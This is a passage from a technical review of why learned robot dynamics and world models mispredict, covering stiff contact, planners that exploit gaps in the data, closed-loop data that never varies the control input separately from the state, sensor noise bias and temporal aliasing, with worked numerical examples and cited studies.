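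Parmar and colleagues' simplest example is a mass that starts 1 metre above the ground, moving vertically at between 3 metres per second downwards and 5 upwards. A network has to predict its velocity one second later. The ground behaves like a damped spring, with a stiffness of either 100 or 2,500 per unit of mass. For each stiffness, they trained 100 networks, each on a different set of 20 noisy examples. On the stiffer ground, the mean squared error against the true answer was 413% higher, the error on the training examples was 197% higher, and the variance between networks was 309% higher.

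According to the equations of motion, a mass thrown upwards slightly faster than about 3.9 metres per second is still in the air after one second, falling at about 5.9 metres per second. A mass thrown slightly slower has just hit the ground, which brings it to a stop. The final velocity goes from −5.9 to zero as the starting velocity drops by about 0.6 metres per second on the soft ground, or about 0.12 on the stiff ground. Twenty samples spread over a range of 8 metres per second are 0.4 apart on average, so the soft transition will usually contain a sample or two, but the stiff one will usually fall between samples.

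Networks tend to fill the gaps between training samples with smooth curves. Many curves fit the samples equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the network learns. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to find smooth fits. Weight decay, which penalises large weights to reduce overfitting, also favours smooth fits. This helps when the true dynamics are smooth, but at an impact the true dynamics change almost as a step. Stiff dynamics also make the training error harder to minimise by giving it steep slopes and local minima.

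Measurement noise could also explain the networks' poor predictions. Near an impact, a tiny error in the measured starting state can change the outcome completely, so even a perfect model would predict poorly from noisy measurements. To separate the two effects, Parmar and colleagues simulated rolls of a 10-centimetre die and ran the exact simulator from the same kind of noisy states that the networks received. The simulator's errors measure the unpredictability caused by noise, and any further error in the networks' predictions comes from learning.

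| Contact | Stiffness | Average deepest sinking into the ground | Exact simulator, one-step squared error | Exact simulator, position error over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2,500 | 12 mm | 0.084 | 4.3% of die width |
| Medium | 300 | 26 mm | 0.011 | 3.6% |
| Soft | 100 | 40 mm | 0.003 | 2.9% |

Noise made hard contact less predictable, but it accounted for only about half of the networks' training error on hard contact. Even after subtracting the simulator's error, networks trained on 5,000 rolls with hard contact had larger training errors than networks trained on 100 rolls with medium or soft contact. The hard-contact networks also had larger generalisation errors, the additional error on data held out from training. Going from 50 training rolls to 5,000 reduced generalisation error more than a hundredfold for medium and soft contact, but less than tenfold for hard contact.

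Over 50 steps, about a third of a second, the difference was even larger, and networks trained on 5,000 hard rolls did worse than networks trained on 50 soft ones. The exact simulator's errors were at least ten times smaller than the networks', and only about 50% larger for hard contact than for soft, so noise explains little of the long-range failure. Unfamiliar data also explains little of it, because the test rolls started from the same range of states as the training rolls.

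Two results are consistent with smoothing being the cause. First, the networks were tuned separately for each stiffness, and the best settings included weight decay for medium and soft contact but not for hard contact. Second, networks that read the last 16 states made better one-step predictions than networks that read only the current state, but did worse over 50 steps of hard contact. Parmar and colleagues suspect that the history helps a network continue a smooth motion, which is the wrong prediction at an impact.

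The experiment, which Parmar and colleagues call an initial study, covered one simulated object without any control input. It may understate the problem for real robots, because real rigid objects usually deform too little to notice. Even the hard setting, which is close to the default of the widely used simulator MuJoCo, let the die sink more than a tenth of its width into the ground.

### Contact models since 2021

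Later models predict contact much better, mostly because their designers no longer ask a single network to find the abrupt changes by itself.

In *Prismatic World Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the errors of single networks to averaging between contact modes, such as a foot that sticks and a foot that slides. Their model has four smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that blends their outputs according to the situation. They trained humanoids in a simulator with soft contact, then tested them without retraining in one with stiff contact. The success rate was 12% with a single network, 24% with an ordinary set of experts, and 88% when the design forced the experts' outputs not to overlap.

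This agrees with the 2021 diagnosis but does not isolate the effect of stiffness, because two simulators can also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues also chose the number of experts by hand and did not test the model on a real robot. *MoRE* (2026) likewise gives each kind of interaction its own expert, but selects exactly one at every step. Its predictions can therefore be discontinuous, whereas a smooth blend of smooth networks can change steeply but remains continuous.

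Other designers give the network information about contact. With explicit contact signals, the model in *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) predicted the motion of handled objects more accurately than an earlier neural model, and its long rollouts were more stable. *FlashNeRD* (Ataei, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) cites Parmar and colleagues on the difficulty of learning contact and leaves collision detection to conventional geometry code. At every predicted state, the code lists the contacts anywhere on the robot, and the network predicts their effect.

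The test used a simulated four-legged robot that had to climb platforms 15 to 19 centimetres high. The robot climbed all six platforms when its planner used FlashNeRD or the full simulator, but only one when it used the older model that FlashNeRD builds on, from *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025). The older model received contact information only at 20 fixed points on the feet and shins, but the platform's edge touched different parts of them as the robot climbed. The models also differed in architecture, so the fixed points may not explain the whole gap in results. Planning took 1.7 seconds per decision, but the robot needs a decision every 20 milliseconds, so the method is still too slow for live control.

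*PaletteSim* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates how a robot or object would move without contact, then uses a network to correct that motion for contacts and joint limits. The network was trained on 251,000 trajectories from four physics engines, and an adjustable input lets it interpolate between the engines' contact behaviour. Removing the calculated free motion made its predictions worse. After calibration, the model matched recordings of a walking humanoid and tossed boxes more closely than the other simulators tested, and a controller trained in it made the real humanoid walk. The physics engines also model contact imperfectly, and in one toss the best prediction from any of the four missed the measured landing point by 7 millimetres.

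These results considerably narrow the scope of the 2021 finding. Networks can predict contact well enough for useful control when engineers supply the contact locations or the motion between contacts, but average errors and success rates do not bound the error at the worst impact.

### Closing the gaps

Collecting more data to fill the gaps works when there are few variables and the dynamics cannot change too abruptly. In the falling-mass example, the final velocity on the stiff ground changes by up to about 100 metres per second for each metre per second of starting velocity. To bring L·b down to 0.1 metres per second, an engineer needs samples 0.002 metres per second apart, or about 4,000 over the whole range, which is easy with one variable and a simulator. If the ground were perfectly rigid, though, the velocity would jump, so no finite L would exist and no number of samples would make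 the bound small.

Learning a separate model for each contact mode avoids the jump. While the mass is in the air, its final velocity is its starting velocity minus 9.8. This is a straight line, which two accurate samples determine. Once the mass has landed and settled, its velocity is zero. Both models are easy to learn, but the engineer also has to know where to switch between them.

Suppose the ground is rigid and the nearest throws on either side of the change in outcome are at 3.7 and 4.1 metres per second. A planner must then treat both outcomes as possible at any speed in between. Each extra throw at the midpoint halves the uncertain range, so ten throws shrink it from 0.4 to about 0.0004 metres per second. With more variables, the boundary between outcomes becomes a surface, and the engineer has to repeat the search all along it.

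The number of modes also grows quickly. A cube can be clear of flat ground or touch it with any of its 8 corners, 12 edges or 6 faces, which makes 27 modes before counting whether each touching point sticks or slides. The approach works best when the engineer can calculate the boundaries. The law of free fall gives a boundary of 3.9 metres per second for the falling mass without any samples, and a collision detector does the same for a robot whose shape is known.

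Physics can also provide a bound on the slope. If the engineer knows that the ground's stiffness is at most 2,500, the equations limit the slope in the falling-mass example to about 100. For a drone in free flight, limits on thrust and mass could rule out a bump like the one in the background section.

The error bound depends on the slope of f − g, however, so the engineer must also bound the network's slope. By the triangle inequality, the Lipschitz constant of f − g is at most the sum of the constants of f and g. Methods exist for tightly bounding a network's constant, but the one Knuth and colleagues considered could not handle networks as large as theirs. The sum can also greatly overestimate the constant of f − g when f and g are both steep and change together. Known slope bounds are therefore most useful where the motion is gentle, and near hard contact a valid bound may be too large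 to certify anything.

### How a planner finds the gaps

A planner that searches for the best result according to the model can end up in a narrow gap every time.

Suppose a network has learned from throws at 3.7 and 4.1 metres per second onto the stiff ground, and fills the gap between them with a straight line. One second after the throw at 3.7, the mass has landed and is moving at less than 1 metre per second. One second after the throw at 4.1, it is still falling at 5.7. An engineer asks the planner for the fastest throw that leaves the mass falling at no more than 3 metres per second after one second. The straight line reaches that limit at about 3.93, so the planner chooses this throw, but the mass is actually still in the air then, falling at 5.9. Throws that the model wrongly predicts will meet the limit make up less than 1% of the full range, but the planner chose one of them.

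With a valid slope bound, a trusted-domain planner would refuse this throw, because the error bound in the middle of the gap would be more than 15 metres per second. With a slope estimated from the two samples, it would accept the throw. The model fits both samples exactly, so the estimated slope of the error is zero.

Choosing among many plans adds a bias even when the model has no particular weak spot. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) calls this the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best of many noisy estimates to be too high. If 9,000 plans are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will be about 3.8 standard deviations too high on average. A standard planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026), which repeatedly samples plans and keeps the best, uses that many model rollouts for each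 decision. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares the inputs that such optimisation finds to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier.

Sommer and Schilling tested their learned planner on a simulated task in which an arm has to move a cube. When a grasp missed the cube, the world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway, and the planner exploited this error. They had limited every action to a fixed number of standard deviations of the demonstrated actions to keep rollouts within the model's support. A near miss can look much like a successful grasp, which may be why the limit did not prevent the problem.

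They then retrained two world models on the planner's recorded attempts, including its failures. The success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with the first model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the second, in a task where an arm that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time. False grasps became much rarer with the first model but did not disappear. *Back on Track* (2026) reports that sampling candidate actions around those of an existing controller also reduced the exploitation of model errors without eliminating it.

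*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some exploitation to remain. The paper calls a model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of at least two policies, or rules for choosing actions. Among all policies that may change over time, a model avoids this only if it ranks every pair correctly or if all policies are equally good in either the model or reality. A model can still be exploitable when the choice is restricted to a finite list of policies.

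The theorem concerns only the order of the policies, so a wrong ranking may cause very little loss. For a relaxed definition of exploitation, the paper derives a planning horizon within which a model is safe. This fits the role of a valid error bound, which limits how much harm the model's mistakes can do but does not stop a planner from favouring them.

Because planners tend to steer into gaps between training samples, their failures can also show engineers where new samples are most needed. A missed grasp in a simulator does no harm, but *SAFER* (2026) notes that exploring unfamiliar situations in driving means failing. Its method therefore produces the failures offline, where an expert annotates them, and refits the model during driving on the states that the planner reaches.

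## When states are covered but control inputs are not

A recording can contain data close to every state of interest and still leave the effect of the control input unknown, if the input never varies separately from the state. The input rarely varies separately in recordings of a working machine, because the controller calculates each input from the state.

### Many models that fit one controller

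Suppose the true dynamics are

x′ = 1.2x + u,

where x′ is the next state. Left alone, the state grows by 20% per step, so the engineer keeps a controller running during every recording. The controller always applies u = −0.7x, and x ranges from −1 to 1. Substituting this rule into the dynamics gives x′ = 0.5x, so the state halves at every recorded step.

The model g(x, u) = 0.5x fits these records perfectly, although it ignores the control input. So does every other model of the form

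x′ = (1.2 + 0.7c)x + (1 + c)u,

whatever the number c, because the terms with c cancel when u = −0.7x. The truth has c = 0, and the model 0.5x has c = −1. With c = −2 the model is x′ = −0.2x − u, in which the input pushes the state the wrong way. To move the state from 0 to 0.5, a planner using that model would choose u = −0.5, and the real state would go to −0.5.

The error of each model is |c|·|u + 0.7x|. The second factor is the distance between the input and the one the recording controller would have applied. It is zero throughout the data, so every value of c fits the data equally well.

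At x = 0.5 and u = 0.35, the true next state is 0.95, but the model 0.5x predicts 0.25. Both x and u are well inside their recorded ranges, −1 to 1 for the state and −0.7 to 0.7 for the input, so a check of each variable's range accepts the query. But whenever the state was 0.5, the controller applied −0.35. The recorded state-input pairs all lie on one line segment, and the query is 0.57 away from the nearest pair. It is outside the convex hull of the pairs and outside the balls of radius 0.1 around them. The data cover each variable well by itself (marginal coverage) but cover the combinations poorly (joint coverage).

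Distance measured jointly over states and inputs gives the right error bound here. The Lipschitz constant of f − g is about 1.22, and 1.22 × 0.57 is 0.7, which is exactly the model's error. However, an estimate of that constant from the records would be zero. Held-out transitions from the same controller would not help, because they lie on the same line and a conformal threshold computed from their residuals is also zero.

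The mistake becomes dangerous when a planner uses the model. If the planner tries to save energy, it will set u = 0, since the model predicts that the state will halve anyway. Starting from 0.5, the real state grows to 0.6, 0.72, 0.86 and 1.04, and only the last value is outside the recorded range. Checking state and input together, with balls of radius 0.1, would have rejected the first step, because no recorded pair lies within 0.1 of x = 0.5, u = 0.

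*Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) analysed this problem for linear systems with random disturbances. The disturbances do not solve it, because the controller responds to whatever state results and the state-input pairs stay on the line. Knowing the controller's gain does not help either. An engineer cannot detect the fault from the same data, because the wrong models fit it as well as the true one does.

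The engineer can still be sure that u = −0.7x stabilises the system, because every model in the family predicts that it will halve the state. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) gives a less obvious example, in which two recorded transitions of an unstable system with two state variables are enough to find a stabilising controller but not to identify the system. Guaranteeing that one controller works may therefore require less information from the data than learning an accurate model.

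### Varying the control input

The usual remedy is to add to the input a signal v that does not depend on the state, so that u = −0.7x + v. The true next state is then 0.5x + v, and the engineer can estimate the input's effect from how the next state changes with v.

The signal has to vary enough, a condition called persistent excitation. Gevers, in *A Personal View on the Development of System Identification*, traces its use in control engineering to Åström and Bohlin's *Numerical Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems from Normal Operating Records* (1966). Formally, the engineer stacks k successive values of the signal into a vector and averages the product of that vector with its transpose over time. The signal is persistently exciting of order k if the resulting matrix stays positive definite, meaning that no fixed weighted sum of k successive values is always zero. A constant signal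 has order one, because the difference between successive values is always zero. A single sine wave has order two, and white noise has every order. Models with more unknown constants need a signal of higher order.

A simpler test applies to a model that predicts one step from the current state and input. The engineer writes the recorded states and inputs as the rows of a matrix, whose rank must equal the number of state variables plus the number of inputs. In the example the rank should be 2, but the original records give 1 because one row is −0.7 times the other. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) points out that the requirement is milder if the engineer already knows how the input acts, because only the states then have to vary. In the example, if the engineer knows that the coefficient of u is 1, the coefficient of x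 can only be 1.2.

Data can pass the rank test and still give a poor estimate of the input's effect if v varies too little. Suppose random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.01 per step and the engineer records 1,000 transitions. If v has a standard deviation of 0.001, the estimated effect of the input has a standard error of about 0.32, against a true value of 1. If v has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error falls to about 0.003, but the state deviates by about 0.12. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports a robot experiment in which stronger excitation likewise pushed the robot further off its intended path.

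Gustavsson and colleagues give switching between controllers as a second remedy. If the engineer also records data with the controller u = −0.4x, the state shrinks to 0.8 times its previous value at each step. A model with coefficients a for the state and b for the input must then satisfy both a − 0.7b = 0.5 and a − 0.4b = 0.8, and only the true values, a = 1.2 and b = 1, do so.

Data collected under feedback can still identify the dynamics. For example, the controller u(k) = −0.4x(k−1), which responds to the previous state, keeps this system stable, and its inputs are not proportional to the current state. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived exact conditions under which a linear controller allows identification with no added signal. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* extends such conditions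 to systems with several inputs and outputs. Feedback can even improve an experiment. For a simple system whose output must not vary too much, Gustavsson and colleagues found that the most informative input combined feedback with white noise, and that an input chosen without feedback generally could not match it.

Persistent excitation is a weaker requirement than joint coverage. After the engineer has recorded with both controllers, the pairs lie on two lines, and the query x = 0.5, u = 0.35 is 0.51 away from the nearest one, so it would still fail a joint coverage check. The fitted model is nevertheless exact there because the engineer knew that the dynamics were linear. Without that knowledge, the true dynamics could also contain any multiple of (u + 0.7x)(u + 0.4x), which is zero on both lines but 0.385 at the query. For a neural network without built-in linear structure, data from two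 controllers are therefore not enough, and the data have to cover the combinations of state and input that the system will meet.

### A car near an obstacle

In June 2026, Yu and colleagues found the same failure in world models that predict from camera images. Their main example is a simulated car that moves at 1 metre per second past a round obstacle with a radius of 0.4 metres. The control input is the steering rate, and the model's input images show the scene from above. They trained the model on trajectories with expert and random steering, but left out every trajectory that ended in a collision.

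The car had often been near the obstacle, so the training data were densest there. But close to the obstacle, only some steering commands avoid a crash. Removing the crashes from the data also removed the other commands, so the recorded steering varied little where steering matters most. Steering at random did not prevent this, because the crashes were removed afterwards.

In the true dynamics, steering changes the car's heading by the same amount everywhere, including near an obstacle. After one time step of 0.05 seconds, full left lock and full right lock give headings about 7 degrees apart. Yu and colleagues computed how strongly the model's predicted latent state changed with the steering command. The response was weak both in the outskirts, where recordings were sparse, and around the obstacle, where they were dense. They then compared the predicted changes with those the encoder produced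 from true images. Near the obstacle, the model underestimated the effect of even small changes in steering, and the underestimate grew as the command moved further from the recorded one.

They also tested whether standard alarms would detect unfamiliar commands. Starting from recorded states near the obstacle, they replaced the recorded command with increasingly different ones and computed three scores for each. They used conformal calibration to set alarm thresholds that accepted 90% of familiar transitions.

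- The nearest-neighbour score stayed below its threshold on average, however far the command moved.
- Ensemble disagreement rose on average, but for some states it fell as the command moved away from the data.
- The third score came from flow matching, which trains a network to turn familiar predictions into Gaussian noise and treats an unusual result as a warning. It responded best, but still accepted some commands that led to a collision.

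The first two scores failed partly because of how they were constructed. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from the model's predicted next state to the next states it predicts on the training data. If the prediction hardly depends on steering, an unrecorded command produces nearly the same prediction as a recorded one, and the distance stays small. The ensemble's ten networks had been trained to reproduce the world model's predictions instead of the true next states, so they could agree perfectly on a wrong prediction.

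### Familiar predictions from unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can test whether the query is familiar, by checking the data for this input in this state, or whether the prediction is familiar, by checking the data for a next state like the predicted one. In the linear example, the two tests give opposite results. The recorded next states fill the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, and the table shows what three models predict for x = 0.5 and u = 0.35.

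| Model | Prediction | Error | Distance from prediction to recorded next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| x′ = 0.5x | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0 |
| x′ = −0.2x − u | −0.45 | 1.40 | 0 |
| x′ = 1.2x + u (the truth) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 |

All three models fit the records perfectly, and the query is always 0.57 from the nearest recorded pair. A test of the prediction accepts both wrong models and flags only the correct one.

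Yu and colleagues prove a general version as their Proposition 1. Fix a state, a recorded input u\* and another input u at distance d from it. For all distances up to some radius r, assume the following:

- The true next state moves by at least m·d.
- The predicted next state moves by at most ℓ·d, where ℓ is smaller than m.
- The alarm score depends only on the prediction, and changes by at most K times the distance the prediction moves.

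Let s be the amount by which the score at u\* lies below the alarm threshold, and e₀ the model error at u\*. Then, for any error level E, every input with

(E + e₀)/(m − ℓ) < d ≤ min{r, s/(Kℓ)}

passes the alarm even though the model error is greater than E.

Moving the input by d raises the score by at most Kℓd, and the right-hand inequality keeps this increase within the slack s. The same move shifts the true next state relative to the predicted one by at least (m − ℓ)d. The original error can cancel at most e₀ of this shift, so the left-hand inequality ensures that the remaining error is above E.

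Setting c = −0.9 in the family of models above gives x′ = 0.57x + 0.1u, which also fits every record, so e₀ = 0. The true response to the input is m = 1, and the model's is ℓ = 0.1. A nearest-neighbour score has K = 1 because it cannot change by more than the prediction moves. If the score at the recorded input is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.05, then s = 0.04, and the proposition guarantees that every input between 0.3 and 0.4 away from the recorded one passes with an error above 0.27. For example, at x = 0.5 the recorded input is −0.35, so u = 0 is 0.35 away. The model predicts 0.285 there, but the true next state is 0.6, so the error is 0.315.

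The guaranteed range is conservative. The prediction 0.285 is a recorded next state, reached from x = 0.57, so with dense data the actual score would be close to zero. If the model ignores the input, ℓ is zero and the score never rises. Fitting the records more accurately does not help, since a smaller e₀ only brings the undetected errors closer to the recorded input. These errors are consistent with the conformal guarantee, which limits only false alarms.

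Yu and colleagues show that if the score also depends directly on the input, the right-hand limit becomes s/(K_u + Kℓ), where K_u bounds how fast the score changes with the input itself. With K_u = 1, the range in which the proposition guarantees acceptance shrinks from 0.4 to 0.036, and the largest guaranteed error falls to about 0.03. This fits the earlier finding of Seo and colleagues that a density score detected far more unsafe states once it included the action.

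Checking whether a query is close to the training data is harder with images than in a two-variable example. The simulated car's latent state contains 544 numbers, and its control input is a single number. Completely reversing the steering can therefore change an unweighted distance less than a small change in the image does. The right weight for the input depends on how strongly it affects the real system, but the training data does not show how strong that effect is.

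### Training the model to respond

Yu and colleagues left the alarm alone and added a training penalty that applies when the model's response to the control input is below a chosen target. The response is measured by the squared size of the derivative of the model's prediction with respect to the input. The penalty applies only to the best-covered part of the training data (30% of the transitions for the simulated car), because forcing a strong response where data are sparse could make extrapolation worse.

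In the first test, each score was used to filter the commands of a controller that steered at random. When a command's score exceeded the threshold, the filter replaced that command with the lowest-scoring alternative it had sampled. The table shows how often the simulated car, and then a real four-legged robot, avoided the obstacles. The robot's model had learned from an hour of collision-free driving by a human operator.

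| Alarm score | Simulated car, ordinary training | Simulated car, with penalty | Real robot, ordinary training | Real robot, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow matching | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Ensemble | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

On the real robot, the ensemble score was used in a filter that looked several steps ahead, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. Each filter had 200 trials in simulation but only 50 on the real robot.

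The penalty also helped on the simulated block-pulling task that Seo and colleagues had used. With the controller and the filter both trained inside the world model, failures fell from 11.8% to 4.7% of 1,000 trials, while unfinished runs rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. Extra caution could explain part of that gain but cannot explain all of it, because with a looser threshold the version with the penalty still had fewer failures (8.5%), fewer unfinished runs (0.7%) and fewer interventions than the version without it.

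The penalty rewards any sufficiently large response to the input, whether or not it is correct. In the linear example, the wrong-way model x′ = −0.2x − u responds to the input as strongly as the true system does, so it would satisfy the penalty. Yet its error at the query is twice that of the model that ignores the input. A penalty on size also cannot ensure that a model responds to every component of the input. In the block task, raising the target by half increased failures to 12.8%, slightly worse than with no penalty. Yu and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to improve detection, with no guarantee of accurate predictions for unrecorded inputs.

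A more obvious approach, training an additional network to recover the control input from two successive latent states, worked less well. Some designers do this so that the model has to retain information about the input. In the car task, it slightly raised the success rate of some filters and lowered that of others. The reason may be that, as in the linear example, a network can recover every recorded input from x alone, as −0.7x, even if the dynamics model ignores the input.

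### Recording other actions from the same state

Larger models have the same weakness. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of world models for robots, includes a recording of a failed attempt to lift a milk carton. A video model given the actions from that attempt generated a successful lift. *MiraBench* attributes such results to training data in which most attempts succeed.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, check whether a model ignores actions by shuffling the recorded actions among different situations and measuring how much the prediction error changes. In the linear example, the error of x′ = 0.5x would stay at zero after shuffling, showing that the model ignores actions. The check would not detect the wrong-way model, because its error would rise just as a correct model's would.

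Hansen and Wang are more optimistic than Yu and colleagues about detecting such failures. They trained a model on 200 simulated tasks and found that three warning signals computed from the model's own predictions tracked its true error on about 9,000 held-out sequences. They conclude that the failures come from poor coverage of states and actions together, which agrees with the car experiment. But the held-out sequences contain the same kinds of action as the training data, while Yu and colleagues deliberately substituted actions that were missing from the data. Hansen and Wang's coverage maps also plot only positions, so the area around the car's obstacle would look well covered on such a map.

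The most direct fix is to record what the missing actions do. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained on one action per situation can fit the data without learning what any other action would do. They took successful demonstrations by a simulated robot arm, kept the actions up to a chosen moment, and altered the rest, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early. They ran each altered sequence to see whether it failed, then retrained existing world models on the results, including the altered attempts that still succeeded.

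In one group of tasks, an existing model retrained only on its original data predicted success for 80% of 484 verified failures. Its scores separated successes from failures no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. Retraining on the altered sequences raised the AUC to 0.74 and reduced the share of failures predicted as successes to 30%, but it also raised the share of real successes predicted as failures from 31% to 38%. Xu and colleagues repeated the retraining to get four models in total, which predicted success for 30% to 43% of the failures, averaging 38%.

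Adding ordinary failures from the robot's own controller helped much less than adding the same number of altered demonstrations. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, the average gap between the model's scores for successful and failed actions was 0.014 with the ordinary failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. An ordinary failure usually differs from a success in its states as well as its actions, so a model can learn to recognise the situation without learning what the action contributed.

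The repair carried over only partly to tasks without altered recordings. The AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.63 in one further group and from 0.47 to 0.59 in another, but stayed at 0.49 in a third. In that third group, the model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failures because it predicted failure in nearly every case, including 99% of the successes.

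## Noise, aliasing and hidden state

Recording the missing actions helps only if the recorded state and control input determine the next state. Otherwise, the same recorded state and control input can lead to different next states, and a model that predicts only one will sometimes be wrong, even if it was trained on a million samples of that exact pair.

The irreducible error is the part of the error that no model with the same inputs can remove. For squared error, the best single prediction at an input z is the average next state, and the irreducible error is the variance of the next state given z. Adding a missing quantity to z, such as the drone's battery charge, can reduce this error.

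### Noise in the measured state

Process noise, such as a gust of wind, moves the system itself. It scatters the recorded next states, but the scatter averages out over many samples. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) found in simulations that process noise limits the accuracy of one-step predictions but does not make longer predictions diverge faster.

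Sensor noise changes only the measurement, yet it can do more harm because it also corrupts the model's input. Suppose the true dynamics are x′ = 1.05x, so the state grows by 5% per step. An engineer starts the system from many states with mean 0 and variance 1 and records one step from each. The sensor adds independent noise with variance 0.25, so the records contain m = x + n and m′ = 1.05x + n′. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of m and m′ divided by the variance of m. The noise terms are independent of x and of each other, so they drop out of the covariance, but n still adds to the variance:

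slope = Cov(m, m′) / Var(m) = 1.05 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.84.

The fitted model is stable, but the real system is not. From a true state of 0.5, the model predicts 0.015 after 20 steps, while the real state reaches 1.33. More samples would make the slope estimate more precise but would not correct it. If the noise had affected only m′, the slope would have been 1.05 on average.

This effect is called attenuation bias. A measurement of 2 is more likely to come from a smaller state with a positive error than from a larger state with a negative error. If the states and the noise are normally distributed, the average true state behind that measurement is 1.6.

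Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, showed that neural networks have the same bias. For a straight line, the fitted slope shrinks by the factor

1 / (1 + (σ_noise / σ_signal)²),

where σ_signal is the standard deviation of the true inputs. Ting trained a network with more than 4,000 parameters on 1,000 points from the line y = 2x, with noise in the inputs. When the noise was a third as large as the signal, the predictions shrank to about 0.9 times their true size, and when the two were equal, to about half. Both results match the formula. Penalising large weights made no difference at any strength.

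Velocities are especially vulnerable to noise because engineers often calculate them from successive positions. If each position has an independent error of 1 millimetre and the samples are 10 milliseconds apart, the calculated velocity has an error of about 0.14 metres per second, which can be as large as the actual velocity of a hovering drone.

### Why held-out error misses the bias

Testing on held-out data from the same sensor does not reveal that the slope is wrong. On new pairs of noisy measurements, the model with slope 0.84 has a mean squared error of 0.47, while the true slope of 1.05 gives 0.53 because it also amplifies the noise in the input. The test measures how well one noisy measurement predicts the next, and 0.84 is the best slope for that purpose. A conformal threshold calculated from these errors is valid only for predicting the next measurement.

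Forecasts become inaccurate when a planner feeds the model's predictions back into it. Only the starting measurement m is noisy, so the forecast should multiply it by 0.8 once and then apply the true dynamics. The best forecast k steps ahead is therefore 0.8 × 1.05ᵏ × m. The fitted model gives 0.84ᵏ × m because it applies the factor of 0.8 at every step. For a measurement of 1 and 20 steps, the best forecast is 2.1 and the model's is 0.03. An engineer would see the problem immediately by comparing 20-step predictions with recordings of the same length.

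### Correcting for sensor noise

If the engineer knows the noise variance, they can correct the fitted slope by dividing it by 0.8. *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise* (Dawson, Hemati and colleagues, 2015) derives the equivalent correction for dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a matrix that maps each snapshot of a system to the next. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023) confirms that noise typically shrinks the growth factors this method finds.

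Dawson and colleagues also estimated that, as a rough rule, this bias matters more than random error when the signal-to-noise ratio times the square root of the number of snapshot pairs exceeds the square root of the number of variables. With 12 variables and a signal twice as large as the noise, four pairs are enough, so the bias is the larger problem in a recording of any useful length.

Another of their corrections does not require a known noise level. The engineer fits the dynamics forwards and backwards in time and combines the results. In the example, predicting m from m′ gives a slope of 0.78. Its inverse, 1.29, overestimates forward growth, while the forward slope of 0.84 underestimates it. Their geometric mean is 1.04, which is close to the true 1.05 and correctly shows that the system is unstable.

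Ting treats the true value of every input to a neural network as an unknown and estimates it together with the network's weights. *Deep learning of dynamics and signal-noise decomposition with time-stepping constraints* (2018) had already used this idea for dynamics, estimating the error of each measurement along with the model. Ting's method requires knowing the noise levels of both inputs and outputs. It works best when the input noise is less than about half the spread of the signal, and the example above is right at that limit.

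### Sampling too slowly

Even perfect sensors lose information if they sample too slowly. An oscillation at 9 hertz, or 9 cycles per second, completes nine-tenths of a cycle between samples taken ten times per second. Going forwards by nine-tenths of a cycle ends at the same point as going backwards by one-tenth, so the samples match those of a 1 hertz oscillation:

cos(2π · 9 · k/10) = cos(2πk − 2πk/10) = cos(2π · 1 · k/10).

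Temporal aliasing occurs when a system is sampled too slowly, so fast motion appears as slow motion in the training data and the model learns the wrong dynamics. The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem requires a sampling rate of more than twice the highest frequency in the signal to rule this out. A signal with frequencies up to 9 Hz therefore needs more than 18 samples per second. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (Nhu, Son and Lin, 2025) applies this condition to world models.

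In *A Sampling Theorem for Exact Identification of Continuous-time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with a rod that turns clockwise by two-thirds of a turn between photographs. The photographs would look the same if the rod turned anticlockwise by one-third of a turn, so no algorithm can tell which system produced them without further knowledge. Zeng and colleagues derive a critical sampling period for a broad class of nonlinear systems. For a simple oscillation, this period is half a cycle.

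The harm from aliasing depends on what the engineer uses the model for. If the full state is recorded, a model that predicts in steps of 0.1 seconds can be exactly right at every sample but give no reliable information about the motion in between. Suppose part of a robot vibrates by 5 centimetres either way at 9 hertz. Its top speed is 2.8 metres per second, but an engineer who mistakes the motion for a 1 hertz oscillation would calculate 0.31. If the vibration is at exactly 10 hertz, every sample falls at the same point in its cycle. The sensor may then read zero every time, and a safety proof that checks only the sampled positions would miss a collision with a wall 3 centimetres away.

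Sampling faster solves the problem if the hardware allows it. Filtering out fast motion before sampling keeps a false slow oscillation out of the records, but the robot still vibrates. Sampling at two different rates can also help distinguish a false oscillation from a real one. At 11 samples per second, the 9 hertz oscillation looks like 2 hertz, while a real 1 hertz oscillation still looks like 1 hertz.

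Nhu and colleagues train their world model on a mixture of time steps from about 1 to 50 milliseconds and give it the step length as an input. With the same amount of training data, the model outperformed conventional models across a range of observation rates.

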